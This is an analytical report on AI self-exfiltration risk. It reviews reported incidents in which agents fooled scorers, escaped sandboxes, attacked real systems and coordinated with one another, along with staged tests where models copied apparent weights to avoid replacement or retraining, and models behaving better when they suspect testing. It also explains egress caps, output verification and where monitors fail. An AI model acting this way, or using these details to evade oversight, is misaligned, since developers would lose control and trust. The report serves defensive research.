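OpenAI's technical report calls the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". Its accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. "Warning shot" might seem like an exaggeration given the report's description.

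Good evidence supports the first description. The agents reasoned mainly about passing a test. They tampered with records to fool an automated scorer, and METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. Some commentators also doubt that the incident was unprecedented. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new and asks why this one attracted so much attention.

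The agents didn't only do their assigned tasks. ExploitGym's instructions were for each agent to use one specific flaw in one program, and the agents knew that Hugging Face was not part of the job. Some stopped working on their own tasks. METR describes agents that risked failing, or ended their own runs, so that others could learn something about the scoring program. One explained, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." An agent that gives up its own task because another agent asked it to has taken on a new goal that nobody at OpenAI gave it.

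OpenAI also describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, long running times and messages between agents. The exact combination was certainly unusual, but its individual parts were not. OpenAI's own account shows agents improvising message boards during training from May onwards, and the long-horizon model broke out of its sandbox without help from other agents. Tasks also often become impossible in practice because a file is missing or a website is down.

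Common Dreams quotes a researcher, Theo Bearman, who called the incident a "quintessential warning shot". That seems a fair description of what agents can do and how far they will go to finish a job, but the incident is not evidence that the models wanted to be free of OpenAI. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in ExploitGym rewarded them for copying a model. For the same reason, the fact that no agent is known to have tried to take the weights is only weak evidence about what one would do if having them were useful.

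## Do models try to copy their weights, and could they?

In staged tests, some models have tried to copy what they took to be their own weights, mostly after researchers gave them a strong reason to. No developer has reported an attempt with real weights. These tests measure whether models are inclined to copy themselves, not whether they can. The results are getting harder to interpret because the newest models often suspect that they are being tested. The evidence that models can find and exploit software flaws is much stronger than the evidence about inclination, but the best-known scores for the full task of copying themselves and staying in operation are more than a year old.

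### How a staged test offers the chance

Researchers test models in invented situations rather than giving them their real weights, since a successful copy could be disastrous. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, the automated audit. One model, the auditor, gets a short instruction about the behaviour to look for, then makes up a scenario and simulates the computer. When the model under test asks to open a file or run a command, the auditor writes a believable result. This continues for up to 30 turns in the paper's experiments, after which other models score the transcript for concerning behaviour.

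In a self-exfiltration test, researchers plant files that look like the model's weights and provide an apparent way to send them outside the company. They often add a motive, such as a memo announcing that the company will retrain the model for a purpose that conflicts with its goals. Because none of this is real, a successful copy shows almost nothing about whether the model could have got past real defences.

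The first well-known experiments, from 2024, showed that models could try to copy their weights, but the results are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested are far behind the best ones. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave models a goal and let them find a note about a replacement with different goals. A few copied what appeared to be their weights over the replacement. Anthropic and Redwood Research gave Claude 3 Opus an easy chance to take its own weights before training that conflicted with its values, and it sometimes did.

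The results depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. The Decoder reported in 2025 that, in Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 often went along with a scenario in which it had already escaped from the company's servers. It tried to escape on its own initiative only in extreme situations, such as when it faced retraining for harmful military work. Going along with such a scenario is much weaker evidence that a model is inclined to escape than trying to escape unprompted.

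A strict count of attempts would include only cases where the model starts copying its weights, without permission, to a machine outside the developer's control. A looser count might add cases where the model looks through the weight files or makes a backup inside the developer's network. The same transcripts could therefore give very different rates. The rate also depends on how extreme the designers make the scenarios.

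For these reasons, the system cards of 2025 and 2026, in which developers describe their tests of new models, don't support a reliable trend. Anthropic described unprompted attempts by Opus 4 as rare and hard to produce, but gave no rate. Its most striking recent figures don't measure how often unprompted attempts occur.

### From 39 percent to 3.1 percent

In November 2026, Anthropic published results from testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3 percent, and the older Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent.

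These figures count any scenario in which the model uses an outside file or credential, so none of them is a self-exfiltration rate. An agent that uses a stray password to finish installing a program counts the same as one that looks for weights. Anthropic had also weakened the sandbox on purpose, which makes forbidden things easier to reach than they should be in normal use.

The 3.1 percent figure isn't an upper limit on self-exfiltration either. A research agent might already have permission to read some weights for its job. If it tried to send them out of the company, it wouldn't need any credential or file from outside its sandbox, so this measure wouldn't count the attempt.

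The results are still evidence of how readily a model exceeds its permissions to complete a task. The high figure for Mythos 5 fits what that model did on real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), affecting real people and organisations. In one case, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

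Nobody has settled why newer models behave better. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether its successors improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. The drop from 39 percent to 3.1 percent should carry over to real work if training is the reason, but much of it might not if the reason is test awareness.

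In the known cases, models broke rules mainly to finish a task. AISI describes another hacking test, which was impossible to complete because AISI had misconfigured it. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. AISI found no damage and no leak. A model like this might try to copy its weights if that helped with a task, which seems a likelier reason to try than a wish to survive. But it would have no reason to hide the copy or keep it running afterwards unless the task required that too.

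### What suspicion does to the evidence

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this without being convinced of it or changing its behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise a test may behave well during the test and differently once it is in use.

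The damage to the evidence can be estimated with a simple model. Suppose a misaligned model takes the bait with probability $a$ in a test it doesn't suspect, and never takes it in a test it does suspect. If it suspects a share $s$ of its tests, the probability that it passes any one of them is

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned}) = 1 - a(1 - s)$$

Let $a$ be 50 percent. A misaligned model that suspects a fifth of its tests passes 60 percent of them, so a run of passes would soon become good evidence that a model is not misaligned in this way. A misaligned model that suspects 96 percent passes 98 percent of them, and an aligned model would also pass nearly all of them, so researchers learn almost nothing from a single pass. Running hundreds of tests would help only if at least some of them fooled the model, and a model that sees through one artificial scenario will probably see through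 others built in the same way. AISI's 96 percent is too high a value for $s$ because it includes cases where the model merely raised the possibility that it was being tested, but nobody knows how much too high it is.

Anthropic's own measurements in the Mythos 5.2 system card, which cheema (2026) highlights in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, point in the same direction, with a lower number. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each audit transcript, and a judge then scored how strongly awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice by the model. The connection was strong enough to count in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse this awareness made the model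 behave.

In an informal experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) found direct evidence that Claude Fable 5.2 behaves better when told about a test. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. In a situation designed to tempt it into cheating, it cheated in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment took a couple of days and tested only one change to one kind of situation, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

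Models also seem to suspect they are being tested most often in the scenarios most relevant to copying weights. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology notes that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The share rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy. A capable model might likewise be suspicious of a folder of weights left next to an open internet connection, because it would be unlikely to find one in real work.

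Better scenarios help somewhat. Ahlqvist and colleagues showed models pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If the audits were perfect imitations, the models would pick them about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked ordinary audits in 10 percent of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8 in 2 percent and GPT-5.5 in 1 percent. The researchers then had a copy of the target model criticise each of the auditor's moves before the auditor made it, which raised the figures to 26, 7 and 6 percent, still far below half.

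The more realistic audits also changed how the models behaved. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for three of the four models and fell for GPT-5.5. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's worst behaviour had been drastic action, such as writing to a regulator, in blunt scenarios where it could not reach a human. The more realistic audits rarely included such scenarios. Less realistic audits can therefore exaggerate a bad tendency as well as hide one.

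Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, argue against dismissing it on the grounds that the model believed nothing was real. They ran simulated copies of the AISI test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people. They found similar results for other companies' models. A belief that excuses whatever the model was about to do offers little protection, so an attempt to copy weights would deserve to be taken seriously even if the model had said it was probably in a test.

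### How good are models at the technical work?

A model would usually have to get past some software protection to copy its weights without permission. Researchers measure this kind of skill with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a secret text, and with longer simulated attacks on whole networks.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a post by AISI, reports results on capture-the-flag tasks and a simulated attack on a company. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview completed most of them. It was also the first model to finish the simulated attack, "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps, from external reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

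Self-replication tests cover the steps before and after a break-in. AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, divides self-replication into getting money and computing power, copying the weights, starting the copy on new hardware, and keeping it running. Each part contains several groups of tasks, which a model attempts separately.

| Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag tasks | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 73 percent solved |
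| "The Last Ones", 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
| "The Last Ones", 32 steps | Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | 16 steps on average |
| ExploitGym, 898 tasks | OpenAI's models taken together, 2026 | 700 tasks solved at least once |
| RepliBench, 20 groups of tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Better than even odds of success within ten tries in 15 groups; 9 groups on the hardest versions |

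The hacking scores are already out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from early September, states that these models match or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal hacking tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 showed that model matching or beating Mythos 5.1 on every such test it reports. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. So 73 percent is best read as a minimum for the current leading models.

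The card for Opus 5.5 adds that Anthropic sees no sign that the model can develop "novel offensive capabilities". But a model probably doesn't need to invent a new type of attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July used previously unknown flaws of familiar types.

Unlike a simulated network, a real one may have staff who notice an intruder and lock it out, so an attacker that succeeds in three of ten tries may not get a second try. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) reports that AISI's December report found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor, although the best model still declined to try in most runs.

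There is less evidence on self-replication. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems, gives success rates on self-replication tasks of about 5 percent for 2023 models and about 60 percent for the best 2025 models. Scores on separate tasks overstate the chance of doing the whole job, because a failure at any stage can end the attempt. If there were four independent stages, and a model had one try at each with a 60 percent chance of success, it would get through all four about 13 percent of the time. In RepliBench, models struggled most with identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

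Those scores come from models that have long since been surpassed. The closest recent evidence comes from tests of whether models can do AI research, which requires some of the same skills, such as setting up and running models without help. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked automatically, largely because of its strong result in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR thought it unlikely, though uncertain, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. A current model would very probably do much better on RepliBench than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but no public benchmark measures whether it could complete the whole sequence against a developer that was paying attention.

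### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to assess models' inclination and ability together. It is a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. It covers rogue deployments in general, and a self-exfiltrated copy would be only one kind.

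Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. It assessed companies rather than particular models, and it intends to repeat the exercise at regular intervals, whether or not anyone is releasing a new model. This matters for self-exfiltration because a company's most capable model may never be released to the public.

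METR organised its evidence much as a detective would:

- Means are the harmful actions that the agents are capable of.
- Motive is whether they might attempt such actions.
- Opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means for a highly robust one that could withstand serious security and monitoring. METR based this reassurance on the models' limited skills, rather than on their good character or the companies' defences, so it holds only while those skills remain limited.

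METR acknowledges that the pilot also had weaknesses. A company could leave at any point before approving the release of its private information, and nobody outside would have known. Companies could remove details from the public report, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the detail was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, partly to keep good relations with the companies. A reader commenting on the summary concluded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." However, the companies had no right to veto the public report, as some did with METR's earlier evaluations.

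After the events of July, METR's conclusion looked too mild for the models that came next. OpenAI's agents gained far more control over a research cluster than they would have needed to start a small rogue deployment. The incident also showed that pursuing a test score is enough motive for agents to attack their own developer's systems, so a rogue deployment doesn't require a model with plans of its own.

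But the agents had not set up a lasting deployment of their own, and they lost their access once responders acted. So METR's judgement that agents could not hold out against a determined effort to shut them down has not been disproved. That judgement was about models from March, and METR planned a second round for late 2026.

### Anthropic's case that self-exfiltration is unlikely

Anthropic has treated self-exfiltration as a separate path to catastrophe in its risk reports since 2025. Anthropic (2025) rated the overall risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible", and the company gave nearly the same rating in its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. In August it raised the rating to "low", mainly because of the incidents in which models entered real systems during hacking tests.

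METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the February report with access to the unedited text. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 added little risk of catastrophe through self-exfiltration, and it found no significant fault in Anthropic's reasoning about that path. It objected to the more general claims underlying that reasoning.

One was about the alignment tests. METR expected that Opus 4.6 could recognise many of Anthropic's artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected the results. METR also listed some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. The model cheated in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for the previous version, although METR did not check the two models in exactly the same way. METR therefore said it was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide misaligned goals from Anthropic.

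METR's other main objection was to the evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made to do that job within three months. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. With so few respondents and some changed answers, the survey is weak evidence of a limit on what the model can do.

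A smaller dispute was about the weights themselves. Anthropic argued that it protected them against some kinds of insiders and that Claude would not get higher permissions than a single insider. METR mostly agreed but pointed out that Claude works in far more places than any one employee, so it has more chances to find a flaw. METR dropped this objection after Anthropic revised the report in March. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all use of Claude Code, up from 10 percent.

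METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That kind of evidence is less reassuring after the events of July, though those involved different models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August covers Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat stronger model for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't intend to release it. The argument is more formal than before. It divides misalignment into a known kind, an unknown kind that appears in many situations, and an unknown kind that appears only in particular ones. The risk from the paths to catastrophe that Anthropic considers is then

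$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \, h_i \, u_i$$

For each kind, $p_i$ is the probability that it exists, $h_i$ is its expected harm, and $u_i$ is the share of that harm that Anthropic would fail to prevent. The formula is true by definition and useful mainly because it shows which estimate each argument is supposed to support. Anthropic doesn't have measured values for these terms.

The arguments about $u$ bear most directly on self-exfiltration. For harms that can be undone, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would make many attempts and that monitoring would catch at least one. This reasoning is sound for such harms. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one in 50 is above 99 percent. But a copy of the weights can't be called back, so one attempt that succeeds before anyone notices the earlier ones is enough to cause irreversible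 harm. Anthropic makes a separate claim for irreversible harms, namely that it would probably catch self-exfiltration and persistent rogue deployments inside the company too, and limit the damage.

Mowshowitz (2026) disputes this claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report. Mowshowitz is not persuaded that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself, and sees no reason to assume that the harm would be small if Model 2 got out. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic recently failed to detect break-ins at real websites during its hacking tests. It had run the tests 141,006 times with unintended internet access, and it noticed the break-ins only when it looked through old records after OpenAI's incident.

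That failure is relevant even though the tests had nothing to do with weights. The later search was thorough. In an account of the four incidents it had found by September, Anthropic reports that Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan and found no other cases of similar severity. Such a search is a good way to find out what happened and might lead to a fix before the next attempt, but it comes too late to prevent a loss that has already happened.

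The August report also depends heavily on its first claim, which is close to the one METR doubted in February. It says that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic accepts that many of the report's other claims would fail if this one were false, and it lists stronger covert capabilities and more awareness of tests among the ways it could be wrong. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of the report, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so.

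Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The rating is plausible for a model that seldom uses what it finds outside its sandbox. But Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested during the kind of evaluation behind this rating, so the rating has to depend more on the argument that Anthropic could stop an attempt than it did for Opus 4.6.

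## What separates a compromised server from a working copy elsewhere?

An intruder who controls a machine in the serving stack still has to reach readable weights, send them out before anyone cuts the connection, and find hardware that can run them. Sending them can be the slowest step because the files are large, and developers can slow it further by limiting how much data may leave, though they can't set the limit below what customers need to receive. A misaligned model could also run without permission on the developer's own machines, which a limit on outgoing data would not prevent.

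### Reaching readable weights

Developers can encrypt stored weights, which makes a copied file useless without the key. But an inference engine normally has to decrypt the weights before computing with them, and the GPU workers then hold them in readable form while the model runs. An intruder on one of those machines may still find only part of the model, which is of little use by itself because an engine can't properly run a model with a third of its layers missing.

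Employees' accounts are another way to reach the weights. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that any employee who needed access had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for each request. The permission then expired automatically. A model with only an employee's password would have failed this check because it would have lacked the physical key and the second person's approval.

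The security standard behind these measures covered attacks by criminals and ordinary employees, but not by insiders who already had access to the systems that process weights. A research agent with permission to run jobs on those systems would be such an insider.

Access also depends on who owns the data centre. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critic's post about the company's safety policy, points out that Anthropic's weights are in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and argues that the weights can be no more secure than those companies make them. This seems right, although a large cloud provider may well protect its buildings and hardware better than a young AI company could.

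### How long the transfer takes

Weights can leave a data centre on a physical object, such as a hard drive, or through the internet connection, as Adam Karvonen notes in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. A model without a human helper can use only the internet connection. Developers can restrict that connection with egress controls, which limit what data may leave a network, where it may go and how fast.

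The time a transfer takes is easy to calculate. For a model with $N$ parameters stored at $b$ bytes each, and a connection that carries $r$ bits per second, it is

$$t = \frac{8Nb}{r}$$

The 8 is there because a byte has eight bits. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

| Speed of the connection | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
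| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

At two bytes per parameter, these times double. The cap also has to apply to the site's total outbound traffic. If a data centre had 20 connections, each with its own cap of 1 megabit per second, an intruder who controlled them all could send the terabyte in less than five days.

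A developer can also cap the total amount of data that leaves a data centre, rather than the speed. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, however they broke in. Few other defences give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the method of attack. But a cap doesn't help with small secrets such as decryption keys, so developers have to protect those in other ways.

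File size is also an imperfect barrier. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a useful copy could be smaller than the original.

Anthropic called its egress controls "preliminary" in 2025 and considered them more experimental than the other main measures it described. It expected to lower the limits on outbound data over time until a thief would find it very hard to get the weights out unnoticed, even after breaking into much of the company's network. It gave no figure for the limits. An early benefit was that Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems before it could restrict it.

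*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the cap on outgoing data into the hardware for the most sensitive models, so that an intruder who controlled all the software still couldn't raise it. The proposal assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and it requires other controls where this isn't true.

### What the extra time is worth

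A cap gives the developer longer to notice a transfer and cut the connection. Suppose security staff have a 5 percent chance of noticing on any given day. If the days are independent, the probability that they notice within $t$ days is

$$P(\text{noticed}) = 1 - 0.95^t$$

For a transfer that takes 2.2 hours, this is about 0.5 percent. For one that takes 93 days, it is about 99 percent.

Treating each day as an independent chance to detect the transfer is generous to the defenders. If staff miss it on the first day because nobody monitors that connection, they will probably miss it on the ninetieth too. But a low cap on outbound traffic can make a transfer easier to see. An intruder who wants to finish quickly has to use a large share of the permitted traffic, so either total traffic rises towards the limit or customers stop getting their answers.

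The events of July 2026 give some idea of how long detection and response take in practice. On 19 July, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time, a 1 gigabit per second connection could have transferred a terabyte out twice.

A margin of 93 days is less comfortable than it sounds, because even a very slow transfer might have got a long way. The people in charge didn't notice the agents' first message board for eight weeks, and in that time a 1 megabit per second connection could have carried about 600 gigabytes. There is no sign that the agents sent any weights.

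### Why the cap can't be very low

A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for the text an AI company sells. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt, cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company generated about 100 billion words a day in early 2024. At six bytes per word, that is 600 gigabytes a day, or an average of 56 megabits per second. A company-wide cap of 1 megabit per second would have blocked 98 percent of it. With a cap just high enough to let it all through, a thief who could use the whole connection could have sent out a terabyte in 40 hours.

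The real situation is somewhat better for the defender, because the figure covers all of OpenAI's models and no single data centre has to carry the whole total. But the figure is nearly three years old, and today's total is surely much higher.

Greenblatt compares a model's size with all the text it will generate in service. The ratio of output to size is probably limited for a company's best model, because a company that expected enormous use would have had good reason to spend more on training a better one. Greenblatt guesses that the output won't exceed the model's size by more than a few orders of magnitude.

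For example, suppose a future model takes up 100 terabytes and writes a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people. At about four bytes per token, the books would take up 32 times as much space as the model. A cap on the total data sent out would then have to be far above the size of the weights, unless the company found ways to send less.

Some ways to reduce the amount of data leaving a data centre are simple. If a model writes several drafts and the customer sees only the best, the others can stay in the data centre, as can most intermediate reasoning. A company can also put its researchers' computers in a separate zone next to the inference servers, so that heavy internal use doesn't count against the limit on what leaves the site. The growth of agents since 2024 has probably had mixed effects, because agents generate far more text but much of it never needs to reach a customer.

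Greenblatt, who doesn't claim to be a security expert, estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to resort to physical theft, and about a 60 percent chance that serious work on the limits would produce at least a useful line of defence. These are one person's guesses, and how well the limits would work depends heavily on traffic figures that only the AI companies have.

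### Checking that the output came from the model

A company that sells its model's answers has to let them leave the server, so *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking them. The paper assumes that an attacker fully controls the inference server and can change any answer before it leaves. An accomplice outside sends requests and collects the answers, which have pieces of the weights hidden in them. Rinberg and colleagues have human attackers in mind, but the check would work the same way against a misaligned model that had taken over its inference engine.

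The method relies on the fact that a language model's output is almost repeatable. The engine picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. Anyone who runs the same model with the same input and seed should get nearly the same text. The check has four steps:

1. A trusted system records every input, output and seed.
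2. An isolated verification server picks some of these records at random and runs them through a trusted copy of the model.
3. It estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose each token, and flags the unlikely ones.
4. Security staff investigate if there are too many flags.

Repeated runs don't match perfectly, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations. In the experiments, about 2 percent of tokens could honestly have come out in more than one way. The check has to accept these differences, which leaves a little room for hidden information. If it would accept any of $k_t$ tokens at position $t$ in the text, then

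$$\text{hidden bits} \leq \sum_t \log_2 k_t$$

The number of hidden bits a token can carry is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the check would accept at that position. This limit is zero bits if the check would accept only one token and one bit if it would accept two. With no check, each token could carry about 16 bits. If 2 percent of tokens had two acceptable options and the rest had one, the average would be at most 0.02 bits per token, or about 0.125 percent of the unchecked amount.

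Rinberg and colleagues measured a looser limit, but a thief could still use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic for a model with 30 billion parameters, the largest they tested. At that limit, transferring a 1-terabyte model from a server that outputs 1 terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

This figure is a calculated upper limit. Rinberg and colleagues worked it out from honest answers to 500 real chat prompts, without staging a theft, and a real thief would probably manage less. However, the models they tested were much smaller than the leading ones. The tests also left out speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up generation with a smaller model, and the check might have to be more lenient with some versions of it. In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) later reported a weaker guarantee than a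 200-fold slowdown.

The check needs little computing power. It takes one pass through the finished text, which is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as writing it, and the server has to examine only a sample of messages. If 1 percent of messages carried hidden data, a random sample of 460 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one.

False alarms could be a bigger burden. At the setting behind the 200-fold figure, the check wrongly flags about 0.01 percent of honest tokens, so about one in 20 honest answers of 500 tokens would contain a flagged token. Staff would therefore have to look for patterns across many answers, and the paper deliberately leaves open how to combine the flags.

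The developer also has to keep an intruder from tampering with the logs, the seeds, the random choice of records and the verification server itself. This is hard for a company whose inference server has already been compromised, though the verification server is easier to protect because it can be slow, simple and almost cut off from the network. The check covers only the answers the service sends out, so backups and developers' tools need their own protection. It also detects leaks without preventing them, unless the company holds back each answer until the check is finished.

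The check would also miss a model that wrote out its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, because an honest second run would produce the same text. This matters little as long as models can't read their own weights while they run.

A company might install such a system even if it weren't worried about theft, because the same comparison reveals bugs and wrongly configured servers.

### Running the copy

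The copy needs hardware to run on. A terabyte of weights requires at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so in practice the copy would probably need two eight-GPU servers. If each GPU cost $3 an hour to rent, the 16 would cost about $1,150 a day, or $420,000 a year.

A government or a large criminal group could easily pay that. A model acting alone would first have to get the money, then pass a provider's identity checks, which were a weak point for the 2025 models in RepliBench, and keep paying the bills. The copy would also need an engine that supports it, and a private model might not run on open-source engines without changes. Current models write code well enough that making those changes probably wouldn't delay a model for long.

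In its 2025 account, Anthropic treats it as a realistic danger that stolen weights could be used on outside hardware, where it cannot monitor them. The need for hardware and money is probably the weakest barrier to running a copy elsewhere, and the developer has the least control over it.

### Does a model need to leave?

A model could avoid transferring its weights by running without permission on the developer's own hardware. Greenblatt acknowledges that upload limits would not prevent this. An intruder in the data centre could use the model there without monitoring, which Greenblatt thinks would probably be much less bad than losing the weights but could still cause huge problems.

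Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed persistent rogue internal deployment separately from self-exfiltration. According to Wiblin (2026), METR had already judged a small rogue deployment plausible when its tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways an "evil Claude" could start one.

| | Copy outside the company | Rogue deployment inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable weights | Needed | Not needed if agents can use an engine that is already running |
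| Transfer | A complete, usable model | None |
| Hardware | Someone has to find it and pay for it | The developer's own |
| Effect of an egress cap | Slows the transfer | Doesn't stop the model from running |
| Effect of output verification | Can reveal hidden weights | None, because the output is genuine |
| After discovery | The developer probably can't shut it down | The developer can shut it down |

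Several defences therefore stop helping. A cap on outgoing data designed to stop the weights from leaving would still let through a rogue agent's emails, commands and passwords, which are tiny compared with a terabyte. Those messages would also pass output verification, because the model did write them. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights makes no difference if the agents only send requests to an engine that has already loaded them. Cloud providers' identity checks don't help either, since the agents don't need to rent anything.

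The developer has to rely instead on knowing what is running on its machines, who started it and whether the GPUs are doing work that somebody requested. OpenAI found this difficult in July, when it overlooked a running version of its research model for six days. It could shut that version down, but probably couldn't have if the model had been running on someone else's hardware. This is a good reason to keep egress limits, even though they don't prevent rogue deployments.

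Egress limits also work better when a developer is good at finding rogue deployments. A cap of 1 megabit per second is useful because sending the whole terabyte would take 93 days, and someone should notice the intruder before then.

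## How should security and oversight allow for a serving stack that fails?

Developers should assume that an intruder, perhaps a model, will eventually take over a machine in the serving stack. Good defences keep that machine from exposing the weights or disabling the company's oversight. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began rebuilding their defences on this assumption, after learning that they had depended on too few barriers. Much of the work is unfinished, and it has slowed research. Security specialists disagree about whether software alone can contain models that find zero-days.

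### Which machines does the oversight trust?

Suppose a company has a monitor that reads every command its agents run. The agent scaffold sends the monitor a copy of each command, so anyone who controls the scaffold can run one command and report another. The company is therefore trusting the scaffold, even if nobody decided to. A proper description of the arrangement would list every machine the company trusts in this way and what would still work if an intruder controlled it. The table gives a rough version for a system whose parts run on separate machines.

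| Machine the intruder controls | What the company can no longer trust | What should still work |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Files and results from that sandbox | Network limits set outside it; the scaffold's record of commands |
| Agent scaffold | Its checks on commands and its record of them | Network records; limits on what its credentials allow |
| Inference engine | The text it reports and the secrecy of its weights | The cap on outgoing data; a way to cut the machine off |
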